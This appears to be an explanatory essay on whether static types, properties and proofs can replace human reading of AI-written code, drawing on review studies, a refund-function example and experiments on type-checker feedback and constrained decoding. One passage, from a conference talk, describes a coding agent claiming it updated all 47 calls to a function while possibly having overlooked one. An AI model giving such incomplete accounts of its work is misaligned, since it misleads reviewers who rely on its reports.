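# Static types, properties and proofs as substitutes for reading AI-written code

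## What a reviewer of AI-written code has to establish

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and revises its work until it marks a programming task as done. Such agents now produce code faster than people can read it. One proposal is for people to stop reading most of the code and instead state what it must satisfy, as types, properties or formal specifications that a machine can check it against. Whether this can work depends on why people were reading the code.

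Code review is the examination of a change to a program by someone other than the change's author, usually before it enters the shared body of code, or codebase. Google requires it for almost every change. In a typical review there, the author uploads the change with a short description. The reviewer opens it in a tool that displays the diff, a comparison of the new lines with the old, and posts comments. The author revises the change and replies, sometimes for several rounds, until the reviewer marks it "looks good to me". The author may then commit it to the codebase. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, people call the proposed change a pull request and its acceptance a merge. The review burden of a change is the human time and attention needed before someone who did not write it can responsibly accept it.

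### What the reviewer has to find out

A reviewer first has to establish that the new code fits with the rest of the program. New code calls functions elsewhere in the program and passes them data, and each side relies on the other to keep to an agreed form. Google's guide for reviewers, *What to look for in a code review*, ranks overall design as the most important thing to cover, and the first point it lists under design is whether the interactions between pieces of code make sense.

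For behaviour, the guide separates whether the code does what its developer intended from whether that intention was good for the users. A reviewer can settle the first question by comparing the code with the intention, but that comparison can't reveal that the developer set out to build the wrong thing. Changes also often answer a written request, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) treats it as a separate difficulty to determine whether a change carries out the whole request accurately.

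A change can also do its own job and break something else that depended on the old behaviour, so the reviewer has to look beyond the diff to rule that out. For security, the reviewer also has to consider inputs the author never had in mind, because an attacker will supply them. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) calls for both a human review of the possible attacks and a check with a security tool before anyone merges code that touches payments, logins, secrets or untrusted input.

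Finally, other people will have to work with the code, and Google requires a separate approval for this. A colleague confirms that the change works and makes sense, but an owner of that part of the codebase must also accept it. The owner is more concerned with whether the team has the expertise to maintain it.

### Finding defects and understanding the code

Code review is less focused on defects than programmers tend to say. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 people at Microsoft review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors such as a forgotten corner case. Twice as many were about making code tidier or more readable. The sample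 is small and comes from one company in 2012, long before coding agents, but a later Microsoft study, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, found almost the same share, 15%.

Bacchelli and Bird found that the hard part of code review was understanding the code. One tester told them that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time", and 91% of the programmers in their study said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One programmer explained that even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading "much more code than that being reviewed". Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding.

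Reviewers need to understand code to find defects, but teams also want that understanding for its own sake. If a checker rules out a class of defect, nobody has to understand the code to look for defects of that class, but nobody learns from the check how the code works. Google gives more weight to whether a change is understandable over time than to whether it is correct. Osmani gives a practical reason to value understanding, which is that code nobody can explain is hard to repair when it fails at two in the morning.

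Agents make it harder for a reviewer to understand a change. A human author has usually thought about why the change takes the form it does, and the reviewer can ask. An agent may reason at length too, but Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Many reviewers also use AI to help them understand changes. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers who described how they use AI in review used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading.

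Reviewers also say that they want different evidence from an agent. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. When asked what would be enough for approval, 55.2% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves if the change came from an AI, against 28.5% if it came from a person. They also trusted test coverage less for AI-written changes. These answers are a problem for anyone who hopes to replace reading with a passed check, although a survey records only what people believe they do. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept short code revisions. Labelling the code as human or AI work made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when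 the code was more complex, so reading is also a less reliable check on harder code.

Correct code can still take a lot of work to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a companion paper from the same survey, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue that a change without a stated reason, evidence of testing or a person answerable for it shifts work onto the reviewer. Osmani gives the example of a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request to OCaml, which the maintainers turned down because none of them had time to review so much code, not necessarily because the code was bad.

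### Why review has become the constraint

Before coding agents, developers spent 10–15% of their time on review, according to earlier studies cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). That was sustainable while writing code was the slow step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens when writing code speeds up. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized business-software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers started using the tools at different times, so the study could compare each person's output before and after, relative to colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

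The firm hit its target, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. It is less certain how much of this AI caused. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a factor of about 1.5 to developers' own adoption and use of the tools. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, and the researchers could not separate its causes.

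Reviewers did not keep up with the firm's total volume of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing grew by half. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review expanded instead, from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

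Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, did not become more common as a share of all pull requests. This may mean that the lost reading had been catching little, but He and colleagues warn that revert counts miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that is hard to maintain, and those problems may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

The paper also reports that, after the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and waiting in a queue. Nobody recorded how many minutes reviewers spent reading, which matters most here. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues take as a sign of more engagement by reviewers, not more rework.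 However, a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

Evidence from beyond this one firm, with its unlimited AI budgets, points the same way. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that AI tools raised commits, the small units in which programmers record their work, by 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to the stages that still depend on people, including review, but it infers this from the pattern of output and did not time those stages. At Meta, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026)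 reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% called review capacity the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined a large collection of AI-generated pull requests on GitHub and found that most received no review.

A good deal of AI-written code therefore already goes unread by people, whether or not anybody chose that. At He and colleagues' firm, the substitute for a human reader was mostly another AI system's opinion. Types, properties and proofs are a narrower substitute, which gives a definite answer to a question that a person has stated exactly.

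### Types, properties, specifications and proofs

Static types, properties and proofs differ in how much of a program's behaviour they can establish. A function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order shows how.

A static type is a label on a value or function that limits what it can hold, accept or return. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects code whose types do not fit together. A dynamic language, such as Python, Ruby or JavaScript, detects such mismatches only when the code runs. A function's type signature is its declared input and output types. For the sorting function, the signature might be "takes a list of numbers, returns a list of numbers", so a reader doesn't have to check whether it could return text. But a function that always returned an empty list would have the same signature.

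A property is a statement about a program's behaviour that should hold for all inputs of some kind. For sorting, one property is that no number in the result comes before a smaller one. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this property but fails another, that the result contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as often as before. A property-based test checks a property on many generated inputs and reports any counterexample it finds. An invariant is a property of the program's stored state that must hold whenever that state can be observed.

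A specification states what a program must do without saying how. The two sorting properties are a complete specification of the result, because for any list of numbers only one answer satisfies both. Few programs are this easy to specify, and writing a good specification can take a lot of work. Many specifications are written in ordinary prose, while a formal specification uses a language precise enough for software to analyze.

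Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a formal specification for every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. The proof adds no requirements to those in the specification. What it establishes depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, including the specification, the checker and any unproved code.

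Types and proofs can overlap. Some languages have types so expressive that a programmer can write a whole specification as a type, and checking the code against that type amounts to checking a proof.

### A refund function with a fault

Consider an online shop that asks a coding agent for a function to refund customers. The shop has three rules. A refund must be a positive amount. The shop may issue one only after it has captured the payment, that is, collected the money and not merely reserved it on the customer's card. And the refunds on an order may not together exceed what the customer paid. The agent writes this, in Python:

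```python
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("refund must be positive")
    if not order.captured:
        raise ValueError("payment not captured")
    if amount > order.paid:
        raise ValueError("refund exceeds payment")
    order.refunds.append(amount)
    send_money(order.customer, amount)
```

Each `if` rejects a request that breaks a rule. The last two lines record the refund and pay it out.

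Suppose a customer has paid 100 for an order and the shop has captured the payment. A request for a refund of 60 arrives. The shop pays it because the amount is positive, the payment is captured, and 60 is not more than 100. A second request for 60 on the same order passes the same three checks, so the shop pays again and has now refunded 120 on an order of 100.

The third comparison is wrong because it checks each refund against the full amount paid and ignores earlier refunds. The error is easy to miss because the three checks follow the same order as the three rules, and the faulty check has a plausible error message. Testing the function with one refund per order will not expose the error either, since the function correctly accepts a single refund of 60 and rejects a single refund of 150.

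## What a type signature lets a reviewer leave unread

The Python refund function begins with `def refund(order, amount)`, which puts no limit on what a caller can pass in or what the function can do with it. To find out whether `amount` is in cents or whole euros, or whether `order` can be missing, a reviewer has to read the body and often its callers. In a typed language, a reviewer can settle some of these questions from the signature alone, because the type checker rejects any body or caller that doesn't match it. How much reading this saves depends on how much information the programmers put into their types, and a signature with only numbers and strings saves very little.

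### Values that look alike

A shop's program might store customer numbers, order numbers and amounts in cents all as plain whole numbers. If a function takes one of each, the type checker accepts a call that swaps the customer and order numbers. A reviewer therefore has to compare each call with the function's definition to check the order of the arguments.

Programmers can prevent this by declaring separate types, such as `CustomerId`, `OrderId` and `Cents`. The type checker then rejects the swapped call, so nobody has to check the order of the arguments. In *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code*, the software company Logic recommends type names such as `UserId` and `WorkspaceSlug` to make it obvious what a value is and where it goes.

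TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types, treats two names for the same underlying type as interchangeable. To make the type checker distinguish them, programmers attach a label to the type that exists only for the checker. Warden's series in *Type Driven Development*, on using types to design software and check language models' output, begins with these "branded types".

The check covers the kind of number and not the number itself. A call that passes the wrong customer's `CustomerId` still type-checks.

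### States that should never occur

Programs often record an order's progress with true/false flags, such as `authorised` (the bank has reserved the money), `captured`, `shipped` and `cancelled`. Four flags allow 16 combinations. If the shop cancels orders only before it captures the payment, it needs just five states, and the other eleven combinations are nonsense, such as an order that is both shipped and cancelled. A reviewer has to check whether any code could produce one of those eleven, and what each function would do if it received one.

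A union is a type that lists alternatives. In TypeScript, with a vertical bar for "or", the five states look like this:

```typescript
type Order =
  | { state: "new" }
  | { state: "authorised"; hold: CardHold }
  | { state: "captured"; payment: CapturedPayment }
  | { state: "shipped"; payment: CapturedPayment; parcel: ParcelId }
  | { state: "cancelled" };
```

The type checker rejects code that tries to build an order in any other state, so the reviewer doesn't need to check either question. Each state also has only the data that applies to it. A parcel number exists only on a shipped order, and code can't use `payment` until it has established that the order is captured or shipped.

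A union doesn't establish that these five states are the right ones. It also doesn't restrict how an order moves between them, unless the functions that change the state have narrow signatures, such as a shipping function that accepts only captured orders.

Unions also make exhaustive case checks possible. A function that handles orders usually has one branch for each state. If someone adds a sixth state, "disputed", the type checker can flag every function without a branch for it. With flags, a reviewer would have to search the whole program for code that needs to change, including files outside the diff. Some languages treat a missing branch as an error by default, and in others programmers have to turn the check on. The ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) recommends treating compiler warnings as errors for this reason. If a function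 has a catch-all branch for "anything else", the checker won't report the missing state. It also does not test whether a branch does the right thing.

### Missing values, errors and side effects

Many languages have a special value, often `null`, that stands for a missing value. In older type systems, a function declared to return a customer could return `null` instead, and the program would crash when other code tried to read the customer's name. Reviewers had to consider whether almost every value might be missing. With TypeScript's strict null checks on, a function that might not find a customer must have the return type `Customer | null`, and the type checker rejects any caller that uses the result without first ruling out `null`. If the return type is just `Customer`, the reviewer doesn't need to consider whether the result might be missing.

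Types can also show that a function might fail. In Python, a function can raise an error that its signature doesn't mention, so a reviewer has to read the body, and the functions it calls, to find out what might go wrong. In Rust, a function that can fail usually returns a `Result`, which holds either the answer or an error, so a reviewer can see from the signature that it might fail. The caller has to unpack the `Result` to get the answer, and the reviewer can go straight to that place to see how the caller handles an error. The caller may still handle it badly, for instance by stopping the whole program.

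A few languages also mark side effects in the signature. A side effect is anything a function does besides computing its result, such as sending an e-mail or changing a database. In Haskell, a function with the signature `Order -> Cents` can compute a price from an order but can't charge anyone. A function that contacts the bank has `IO`, for input and output, in its type. A reviewer worried about payments can skip every function without `IO`. TypeScript, Java and Rust have no general marker for side effects, so a function in those languages can pay out money without its signature showing it.

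### Functions that work on any type

A signature can also be informative because of what it leaves open. In Haskell, a function of type `[a] -> [a]` takes a list and returns a list of the same type, where `a` stands for any type. The function has to work on lists of prices, customers or anything else, so it can't do anything that depends on what the items are, such as raise a price or make up a new customer. *Parametricity* (Milewski, 2014) explains that the function can only rearrange, duplicate or remove items.

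Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed that a type of this kind implies a theorem about every function that has it. Call the function r, and let f be any function that converts a single item into something else. Write "map f" for applying f to each item of a list. Reasonably Polymorphic's *Theorems for Free* gives Wadler's result for this type in Haskell notation as

map f . r = r . map f

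where the dot means "after". In words, converting the items and then applying r gives the same list as applying r and then converting the items. *Theorems for free for the unenlightened* illustrates this by treating words as lists of letters. If r turns "schooled" into "shoe", it must turn "SCHOOLED" into "SHOE".

This means that one test on three different items shows what r does to every list of three items. Suppose r turns the list 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1. For any other list of three items, let f replace 1 with that list's first item, 2 with its second and 3 with its third. By the theorem, r must then return the third item followed by the first. Lists of other lengths need their own tests.

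A reviewer learns little by comparison from the type of a function from integer to integer. With 32-bit integers, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The type allows any of 4.3 billion outputs for each input, and the result for one input implies nothing about the result for another. The reviewer has to read the body or find other evidence of what the function does.

Functions that work on any type have a property called parametricity. Because of it, a reviewer who sees such a function applied to a list of orders knows that it hasn't changed an amount or added an order that wasn't already in the list. The function may still have dropped an order that mattered, or even all of them.

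The theorem holds only as far as the language enforces it. In TypeScript, a function on lists of any type can check at runtime whether an item is a number and drop it if it is. The function can also have side effects.

### Ownership in Rust

Some of the worst faults in C and C++ come from how programs use memory. A program may use memory after releasing it, or one part may change data while another is reading it. These faults are hard to catch in review because whether a few lines are safe can depend on what distant code does with the same data.

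Rust's type system gives every value one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, but at any moment either several borrowers may read it or a single one may change it. If a function takes ownership of a value, the caller can't use that value afterwards. The compiler enforces these rules, so a reviewer of ordinary Rust doesn't have to check what releases the memory or what else might be changing it. Programmers can also use ownership to enforce rules unrelated to memory. For example, if the function that captures a payment takes ownership of the card authorisation, no later line can capture that authorisation again.

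Google's Android team has published some of the few figures on how a type system affects review. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. Among medium and large changes, developers rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

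These figures come from company records, not an experiment. The teams chose which code to write in Rust, and Vander Stoep attributes part of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to growing experience with the language. He doesn't say whether the 25% measures reading time or the time between opening a change and accepting it. C++ also has static types, so at most the comparison shows the value of Rust's stricter rules, not of static types in general. Even so, the records are direct evidence that reviews took less time, which most studies of types don't provide.

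About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, which allow operations the compiler can't check. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons why this code has caused less trouble than the same amount of C++. Reviewers give it extra scrutiny, and developers wrap each block in a small module with a safe interface, so a reviewer can judge whether it is sound without reading the rest of the program.

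### Private constructors and the refund function

Programmers can use the same arrangement to enforce their own rules. A constructor is the code that creates a value of a type. If the constructor is private, only code inside the type's definition can call it, so every value of that type has passed that code's checks. Whether the rule holds then depends on a few lines rather than the whole program.

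Here is the refund function again, in TypeScript, with two such types. Amounts are in cents.

```typescript
export class RefundAmount {
  private constructor(private readonly value: number) {}

  static parse(value: number): RefundAmount | null {
    return Number.isInteger(value) && value > 0
      ? new RefundAmount(value)
      : null;
  }

  inCents(): number { return this.value; }
}

export class CapturedPayment {
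  private refunded = 0;

  private constructor(
    private readonly customer: CustomerId,
    private readonly paid: number,
  ) {}

  static capture(hold: CardHold): CapturedPayment {
    return new CapturedPayment(hold.customer, collectMoney(hold));
  }

  refund(amount: RefundAmount): "refunded" | "exceeds payment" {
    const cents = amount.inCents();
    if (cents > this.paid - this.refunded) return "exceeds payment";
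    this.refunded += cents;
    sendMoney(this.customer, cents);
    return "refunded";
  }
}
```

The shop's first rule was that a refund must be positive. Other code can get a `RefundAmount` only from `parse`, which returns `null` for anything but a positive whole number. The second was that the shop must have captured the payment, and other code can get a `CapturedPayment` only from `capture`, which collects the money. So `refund` no longer needs to check either rule, and a reviewer doesn't have to look for a check there or in the code that calls it.

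The third rule, that refunds may not together exceed the payment, still depends on an ordinary comparison. This version subtracts earlier refunds, so a second refund of 60 on an order of 100 now fails. But the type checker would also have accepted the agent's original mistake, `cents > this.paid`, because both sides are numbers.

Types reduce how much code a reviewer has to read to find the mistake. In the Python version, any code in the program can empty the list `order.refunds` or call `send_money` directly, so even after correcting the comparison, a reviewer would have to search the rest of the program to establish that the rule holds. In the TypeScript version, only code inside `CapturedPayment` can change `refunded`, so the reviewer can concentrate on about thirty lines.

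That depends on three conditions. The function `sendMoney` has to be private to the same file, or other code can pay customers without going through the check. Two requests that arrive together must not load separate copies of the payment from a database, because each copy would have its own running total. And nobody may bypass the private constructor with a type escape, a construct that tells the checker to accept code without checking it. In languages whose types can serve as specifications, a type could state the third rule, but the code would then need a proof that it follows the rule.

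### Experiments with human programmers

The best-known experiments on whether static types help people predate coding agents, and they timed programming tasks, not reviews. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) compared Java, which has static types, with Groovy, a dynamic language similar enough to serve as Java without the types. The researchers recruited 36 people, mostly students, of whom 33 finished. Each person did nine tasks in both languages, on two programs of about 1,300 lines with the same structure. The researchers had renamed everything in one program so that a video game looked like an e-mail program. They measured the time until the code passed a set of tests.

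Types helped most with type errors. In one task the faulty code passed two arguments in the wrong order. The Java checker reported the mismatch, while the Groovy program failed later and somewhere else. The median repair took 116 seconds in Java and 750 in Groovy, and for the other type error the medians were 197 and 813 seconds. Participants were also faster in Java on four of the five tasks that used unfamiliar, undocumented classes. In Groovy they tended to switch between files more often, which Hanenberg and colleagues suggest as a reason for the extra time. This matters for review because a reviewer who has to open fewer files has less to read.

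Static types gave no such advantage for semantic errors, such as a missing function call, where the types match but the behaviour is wrong. On those tasks, each group was faster in whichever language it used second, so practice mattered more than types. The fault in the refund function is a semantic error.

Dan Luu's *Literature review on the benefits of static types* (2014) criticises this experiment and most others like it. The tasks avoided loops and recursion, so all the bugs were trivial. The researchers had also removed hints about types from the names in the code and supplied no comments or documentation, which Luu called "an unusually hostile environment to find bugs in". On all but the two type-error tasks, the differences between programmers were much larger than the difference between the languages. The Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing, where is it?*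 (2014) notes the same pattern in an earlier experiment with two C compilers. Working without argument checks slowed people by about 10%, which was roughly a fifth of the variation between individuals.

Andreas Stefik, one of the researchers on the Java and Groovy study, replied on Twitter that this was "a serious misrepresentation of our studies" and that the subject was well studied. Luu stopped reading the thread and records no more detailed reply. The paper answers part of the criticism. Everyone worked in both languages, and the comparison was mainly between each person's own times, so large differences between people don't undermine it. The point about names is harder to answer, because real Groovy code would usually contain some of the hints that the researchers removed. The experiment therefore probably overstates what types add. In August 2026 Luu called the study's result meaningless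 for tasks that take up a professional's time. That seems right for large pieces of work, although a swapped pair of arguments is just as easy to miss in a large program.

For *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had already fixed in public JavaScript projects. They went back to the code just before each fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran two type checkers. Each checker reported an error on 60 of the bugs, or 15%, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Strict null checks, then new in TypeScript, accounted for 22 of the 60 bugs it detected. Of the bugs that neither checker could detect, 78% were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do.

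All 400 bugs had already reached the shared code, often after passing tests and review. Gao and colleagues therefore think 15% understates what type checkers catch, because programmers fix many type errors before sharing their code. But the researchers knew where each bug was when they chose the annotations, which could have raised the figure. About 85% of these bugs would have passed the type checker, which is a reason not to skip reviewing a change merely because it type-checks.

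Comparisons of whole projects have been less conclusive. Computer Things' *Science Turf War* (2019) describes a 2014 study of 729 GitHub projects that reported modest advantages for strong and static typing. Luu noticed that the "TypeScript" projects the study named were written in C++. A 2019 attempt to reproduce the results found a significant difference for only four of the 17 languages, and the original researchers replied that their findings still held. A later paper by Bogner and Merkel, also called *To Type or Not to Type*, found that bug fixes made up a larger share of changes in TypeScript projects than in JavaScript ones, 0.206 against 0.126. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of types, because teams choose their language and differ in how they label bug fixes.

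Only one of these studies examined what people read. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (Flint, Dyer and Sharif, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 22 people, mostly undergraduates, while they summarised short TypeScript programs and looked for bugs, with or without type annotations. When annotations were present, participants did not look more often or for longer at the lines that could carry them. They seldom looked back at those lines, and annotations did not change how many answers were correct. Yet 23 survey respondents said that annotations help them understand code.

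The sample was small, and two of the four bugs were so hard that almost nobody found the faulty line, so the study could easily have missed an effect on accuracy. Participants also had to work on the code they were given and had no reason to use a signature to decide what to skip. Still, the result suggests that adding annotations doesn't reliably make code easier to understand. The stronger case for types is that the checker rules out some errors whether or not anyone reads the annotations.

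### Verification and understanding

*Types Are for Humans* objects to relying on types for AI-written code because "verification isn't the same as understanding". It argues that types, like many other programming tools, make up for human weaknesses, such as forgetting what a variable holds halfway through a function, whereas a language model can keep the whole file in view. The essay says that Claude, Anthropic's model, instead misunderstands the request, doesn't know about a special case in the business, or makes a wrong assumption about how an outside service behaves. It recommends talking with the model rather than using a type checker to address these errors, but gives no counts of them.

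The essay is right about misunderstood requests. The refund code would still pass the type checker if the shop had wanted refunds to include return postage and nobody had told the agent. A high share of the bugs that Gao and colleagues' checkers missed were specification failures, which also supports this. Even the ploeh blog, which argues for the strictest possible types in code that no human reads, accepts that misunderstood requirements would remain.

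Types help with special cases only once somebody has included them in the type. If a developer adds "disputed" to the union of order states, the exhaustiveness check finds every function that ignores disputed orders, but it can't warn about a state that nobody put in the union. Similarly, a `Result` type makes the code handle a bank's refusal of a payment only if whoever described the bank's replies included refusals.

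The essay's point about memory is about what a model needs to write the code. A reviewer didn't write the code and doesn't have the whole program in mind. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding the code is the hard part of review. Types reduce how much of a program a reviewer has to understand to answer a particular question. To be sure that no refund is negative, a reviewer only needs to understand `RefundAmount`. That reviewer still won't know why the shop has five order states, or whether the team could repair the payment code in an emergency. The essay says that types still make sense for large teams, long-lived programs and safety-critical systems, which are also the settings where someone is most likely to be reviewing the code.

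It also lists drawbacks of types, including more text for the model to process and more complicated code. Willison (2026), a programmer with more than 25 years' experience, had long avoided type annotations because they slowed him down, but now finds them much more attractive because a coding agent writes them. The reviewer still has a longer file to look at.

Finally, types matter more to a reviewer, if anything, when a model can rewrite a function in seconds, because each rewrite produces a new body that nobody has read. The essay argues that they matter less because code becomes disposable. But if the signature stays the same and the new version type-checks, everything the reviewer had relied on the types for still holds, and only the rest needs checking again.

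## Type errors as feedback to the model that writes the code

A type checker can also save a reviewer work before the review begins. A coding agent can run the checker on its own code, read the error messages and fix the mistakes, so the reviewer never sees them. Researchers have mostly measured the benefit by how often a model's code compiles or passes tests, and none of the experiments below measured how long a reviewer took.

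### Edit, check, error message, revision

Kyle Into, who works on Meta's Python type checker Pyrefly, gave an example in *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, a talk at the programming conference PyCon DE. He asks Claude to add an argument to a function. Claude searches for the function's calls, edits them and reports that it has updated all 47. A reviewer could check all 47 and still not notice that Claude had overlooked a call, because an overlooked call doesn't appear in the diff.

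An agent that uses a type checker runs it after making edits. The checker returns a file name, a line number and a description of the error, for instance that a call passes two arguments to a function that now needs three. The agent adds this message to the text that the model reads before its next step. The model corrects the call and the agent runs the checker again, repeating the process until no errors remain. An agent that adds "disputed" to the shop's order states could fill in the missing branches in the same way before anyone opens the diff.

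Into recommends type checking for this loop because it is fast enough to run on every edit, whereas a test suite can take minutes. A type error can also appear closer to the cause of a fault than a crash does. In another of his examples, a missing value could crash the program in many places, but the checker reports one error, in the function whose signature didn't allow for a missing value.

Several companies have built this feedback loop into their products. Anthropic's *TypeScript LSP* describes an add-on that gives its agent, Claude Code, error checking across a whole project. Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)* describes an agent tool that returns the result of each edit along with any type errors the edit introduced.

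AI agents often introduce compiler errors while they work. In *Trellis*, Du, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave three models, ranging in size from 30 to 120 billion parameters, real programming tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. Depending on the model, 24–37% of the attempts that produced a final change introduced at least one compiler error, a category that includes type errors. Of the attempts that introduced errors, 30–74% still had errors at the end, in some cases because the agent never compiled the file after breaking it. Over half of the successful repairs changed only one to five lines, but an average repair took between one and a half and three and a half minutes. A person has to fix any errors the agent leaves or send the change back.

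Even the simplest version of the loop can make much more code compile. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 small tasks in C and let each model see the compiler's messages and try up to five times. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers compared the programs with reference solutions instead of running them, and found them about as similar as before, so the experiment is no evidence that more of the programs worked.

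### Type-constrained decoding

In the loop above, the checker runs after the model has written some code. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) instead checked types while the model was writing.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Type-constrained decoding adds a test before the software accepts the pick:

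1. The software picks a candidate token.
2. A program called a completion engine checks whether the code so far, with the candidate added, can still become a well-typed program.
3. If it can, the software adds the token and the model moves on to the next position.
4. If it can't, the software sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the other probabilities and picks again.

The model can stop only when the program is complete and well typed. An ordinary type checker can't do the second step, because it judges finished programs and would report an error in almost any half-written line. In symbols, let L be the set of well-typed programs. The completion engine has to decide whether the partial program s belongs to

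Lᵖ = { s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }.

The paper illustrates this with a function that decides whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` takes a string, but `num` is a number. Without the completion engine, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but doesn't compile. The engine rejects that continuation because the first argument would then be a number. To check whether any continuation would work, it searches the operations available on a number and the types they produce. It finds that calling `num.toString` returns the string that `parseInt` needs, so it accepts `.toString()`. CodeLlama generated this continuation and completed the function correctly.

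Mündler and colleagues tested six models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, all small or old by the standards of late 2026, on two collections of short programming exercises called HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, type constraints reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Preventing only syntax errors would have reduced it by at most 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of solutions that passed their tests rose far less, by a relative 3.5% on average, though it rose by 37% when the models had to repair programs that hadn't compiled. Generation took about 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

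Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later tested the same six models and got a different result. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, they report that the models almost always passed more tests without the constraints. At the least random setting, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, solved 82.3% of the HumanEval exercises without constraints and 72.3% with them.

The completion engine covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used the constraints only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without them. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program, including many that would have compiled anyway. They also ran the engine's checks on 4,231 programs that the smallest model had written without constraints and that compiled. The checks rejected 982 of them.

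One of those programs calls a function `isPalindrome` that the model defines further down the file. TypeScript allows this, but the completion engine rejects calls to functions that haven't been defined yet. With constraints on, the engine allowed the model to complete the letters `is` only to a name that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. It then added a helper function that nothing calls. The finished program compiled but gave wrong answers.

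Replacing a program that doesn't compile with a wrong one that does makes a reviewer's job harder, because somebody now has to find the mistake, whereas anyone could have rejected the original without reading it. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) similarly objects that constraints exclude ill-typed programs without teaching the model anything about types, and may only lead it to write a well-typed program that is still wrong.

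An engine that accepts every valid program avoids the problem with `isPalindrome`. Biagiola and colleagues built one for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, though it checked only syntax. With it, the share of files that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 40.3% to 41.3% for one with 32 billion. For a newer model with 80 billion parameters, it stayed at 62.5%. Stronger models make fewer syntax errors, so the constraints have fewer to prevent.

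Du and colleagues' *Trellis* system instead uses the real C, C++ and TypeScript compilers, adapted to check code while the agent is still writing it. When a compiler reports an error, the system goes back to a point shortly before the mistake and lets the model try again. If that keeps failing, it returns the error to the agent. For the weakest of the three models, the share of changed files that compiled rose from 84.4% to 94.9%, and the average share of tests passed rose from 61.2% to 68.0%. For the strongest, the share of files that compiled rose from 96.3% to 98.9%, and the share of tests passed rose from 73.4% to 75.4%. The share of tasks on which every test passed barely changed for any model, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

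### The 94% figure

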